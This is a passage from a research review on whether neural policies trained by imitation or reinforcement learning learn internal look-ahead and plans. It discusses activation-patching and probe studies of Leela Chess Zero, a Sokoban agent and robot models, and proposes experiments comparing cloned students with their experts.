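Chen and colleagues came closer to finding a representation of outcomes. They trained a Decision Transformer to predict returns as well as actions in a task where the agent must pick up a key and later reach a door. The predicted return changed with events during the episode, and the model attended to the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door. But they had trained the model to make these predictions, and they did not test whether the predictions influenced its actions.

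### Look-ahead in a chess network

Better evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move.

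This network is itself a student, and its expert is a search program. An earlier version of the engine searched many positions, and the network learned to reproduce the results. If the search examined move a on N(a) of its N visits, the loss for the move probabilities is

L = − Σ (N(a)/N) · log π(a | s)

This resembles the policy distillation of 2015, but Leela's training is not pure imitation because another part of its network learns to predict who will win.

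In one of the test puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, then used activation patching to find out which information Leela relied on:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
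2. Make a small change to the board that spoils the correct move, such as adding or removing a piece, and run the network again.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), fall.

In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, patching the one with the largest effect lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Information about the later move therefore helps determine the first one.

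The team also used a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a particular fact from the network's activations. It predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the patching results are stronger evidence. In another test, the team set one of about 1.5 million attention weights to zero. This weight carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Removing it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

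These were difficult puzzles that Leela had solved, so the results do not show that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy was low by then. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to another. The effects depended strongly on the type of puzzle, which suggests a collection of partly specialised mechanisms more than it suggests a single general search procedure.

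### Finding the right move without playing it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, determined which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these cases. Patching gave a pattern similar to the one in puzzles that Leela solved, and a probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

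The later layers seemed to favour safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

Sandmann and colleagues also compared the network with its expert by running the search used in training on the puzzles where Leela had found the correct move and then dropped it. On average, the search gave that move 93.1% of its visits, so the network had departed from its expert after finding the expert's answer. The researchers think such positions probably never occurred in training, and that a preference for safety that works in ordinary games carried over to them.

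In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela's network also predicted a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it preferred. An agent that consistently chose moves for their outcomes would have played the correct move. Look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to show that it pursues a goal, because other learned habits can override the look-ahead.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) describes a similar case in a newer Leela network. In a position where the queen could give immediate checkmate, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. The paper traces the checkmate's lower probability to too much weight on defensive considerations around one pawn.

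### Copying a search engine's evaluations

Strong play alone is weaker evidence of look-ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict how the chess engine Stockfish rates each legal move. They trained it on 15.3 billion ratings, each an estimated chance of winning. The program predicts a rating for every legal move and plays the one with the highest.

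The student reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, below the 2711 of its expert, Stockfish. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain the result. Ruoss and colleagues did not study the network's internals. The student may represent future moves, as Leela does, or it may have learned to recognise promising positions without working out how the game would continue.

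The student also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves had predicted winning chances near 100%, it might choose one that led to checkmate in five moves over one that did so in three, then switch to a different approach on its next turn. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that used Stockfish to choose among such moves. The student selected moves by their predicted outcomes, which is closer to pursuing a goal than plain cloning is, but it did not keep to a plan.

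### A planner trained by reinforcement learning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard for planning than look-ahead. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the result influences what it does. They tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban. The agent has a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, but no built-in game model or search procedure.

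The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square on the board, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait for five steps before moving, these routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent were still working on its plan.

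They then altered the plans in levels built with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never step here" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90–99% of trials and pushed a box along it in 56–81%. With vectors from untrained probes, the corresponding rates were 28–34% and 4–32%. These plans clearly influence the agent's behaviour. The evidence that it evaluates them is less systematic, consisting mainly of examples in which it drops a blocked route or assigns a box to a different target.

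Gato also learned Sokoban, by imitating a different expert, and reached 68% of that expert's score. Nobody seems to have tested whether it acquired anything like these plans.

### Robot policies trained by imitation

Researchers have begun to look inside larger cloned policies, mostly robot models that learned from human demonstrations. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how the model's encoding of a scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Probes that used OpenVLA's internal activations did better than probes that used only its encoding of the current scene. They conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. A simpler explanation is that the activations contain the arm's next movement, which would also help a probe predict how the scene will change. Molinari and colleagues did not test whether OpenVLA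 uses the information the probes detected to choose its actions.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot model's activations during one task and inserted them while the model attempted another task in a different scene. With π0.5, the arm followed the path from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, regardless of what was in front of it. The effect was much weaker in two other models. On a real arm, the researchers inserted recorded activations after moving the object 10–15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the gripper closed at the object's old position, on the wrong block or on empty air.

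Grant and colleagues interpret this as a stored movement tied to fixed coordinates. However, in the main experiment they overwrote activations in the part of the network that generates movements, and did so at every step. If those activations already encode the chosen movement, a network that plans would replay it too.

These models' behaviour without intervention is more telling. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that could put a can of soup in a basket, but dropped the soup on the floor after they moved the basket five centimetres. They also cite a benchmark in which small changes to objects' positions reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 38% at best. The cloned policies mostly failed these versions of the moved-target test.

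### Comparing a student with its own expert

Researchers would need to compare a student's internals with its expert's to find out how cloning affects a plan. No published study seems to have done this for a reinforcement-learned expert and a plain clone. *RAIL* (2026) trains an expert and a student to share an internal representation, after which a new policy trained only on the expert's observations also works on the student's observations. But because this training forces the two representations to match, it does not show whether they would match after ordinary cloning.

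Sokoban would be a good place to start, because Bush and colleagues have already found plans in an expert. The comparison would need several controls:

- **Architecture.** The clone should have the same kind of network as the expert, since a different one might be unable to hold the same plan or might store it in a form that the probe misses.
- **Score.** The two should solve about the same share of levels. Otherwise, a missing plan might only mean that the clone is a poor copy.
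- **Observations.** Both should see the same things, so that privileged information cannot explain a difference between them.
- **Ordinary variation.** A second expert, trained in the same way from different random weights, would show how much two networks differ even without cloning.

The probe must also be too simple to do the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reduces the risk of the probe planning by having it predict a whole route at once, so that it cannot work out each step from the previous one.

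Researchers could then repeat the route-changing experiment on the clone. If the clone took the long route as reliably as the expert, cloning would have passed on a working plan. If the clone scored as well as the expert but no intervention on a plan had any effect, it would probably be choosing its moves in some other way.

### From one game to hundreds of tasks

Leela shows that a network trained largely to copy a search can learn to look ahead, so imitation can produce more than reactions to the current situation. But Leela's network plays only one game, which rewards looking ahead, and it learned from an expert that searched. Most of Gato's experts did not search when they acted, and quick reactions may be enough for tasks such as Pong or walking. Gato's single network also had to learn hundreds of tasks, and Sokoban was only a small part of its training.

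Single-game networks are also easier to study. Leela and the Sokoban agent each have a separate set of activations for every square of the board, so researchers know where to look for a future move. Gato's sequences mix image patches, joint readings and actions, and a plan could be spread across many tokens.

BabyAI would be a practical place to look for plans inside a generalist agent. Researchers could rerun the scripted bot that JAT imitated and record its subgoal at every step. The best subgoals to test are those missing from the written instruction, such as fetching a key for a locked door, because a probe could otherwise detect the instruction's words instead of a plan. If a probe found such a subgoal in JAT's activations, researchers could edit the activations to encode a different one and see whether JAT went to a different object.
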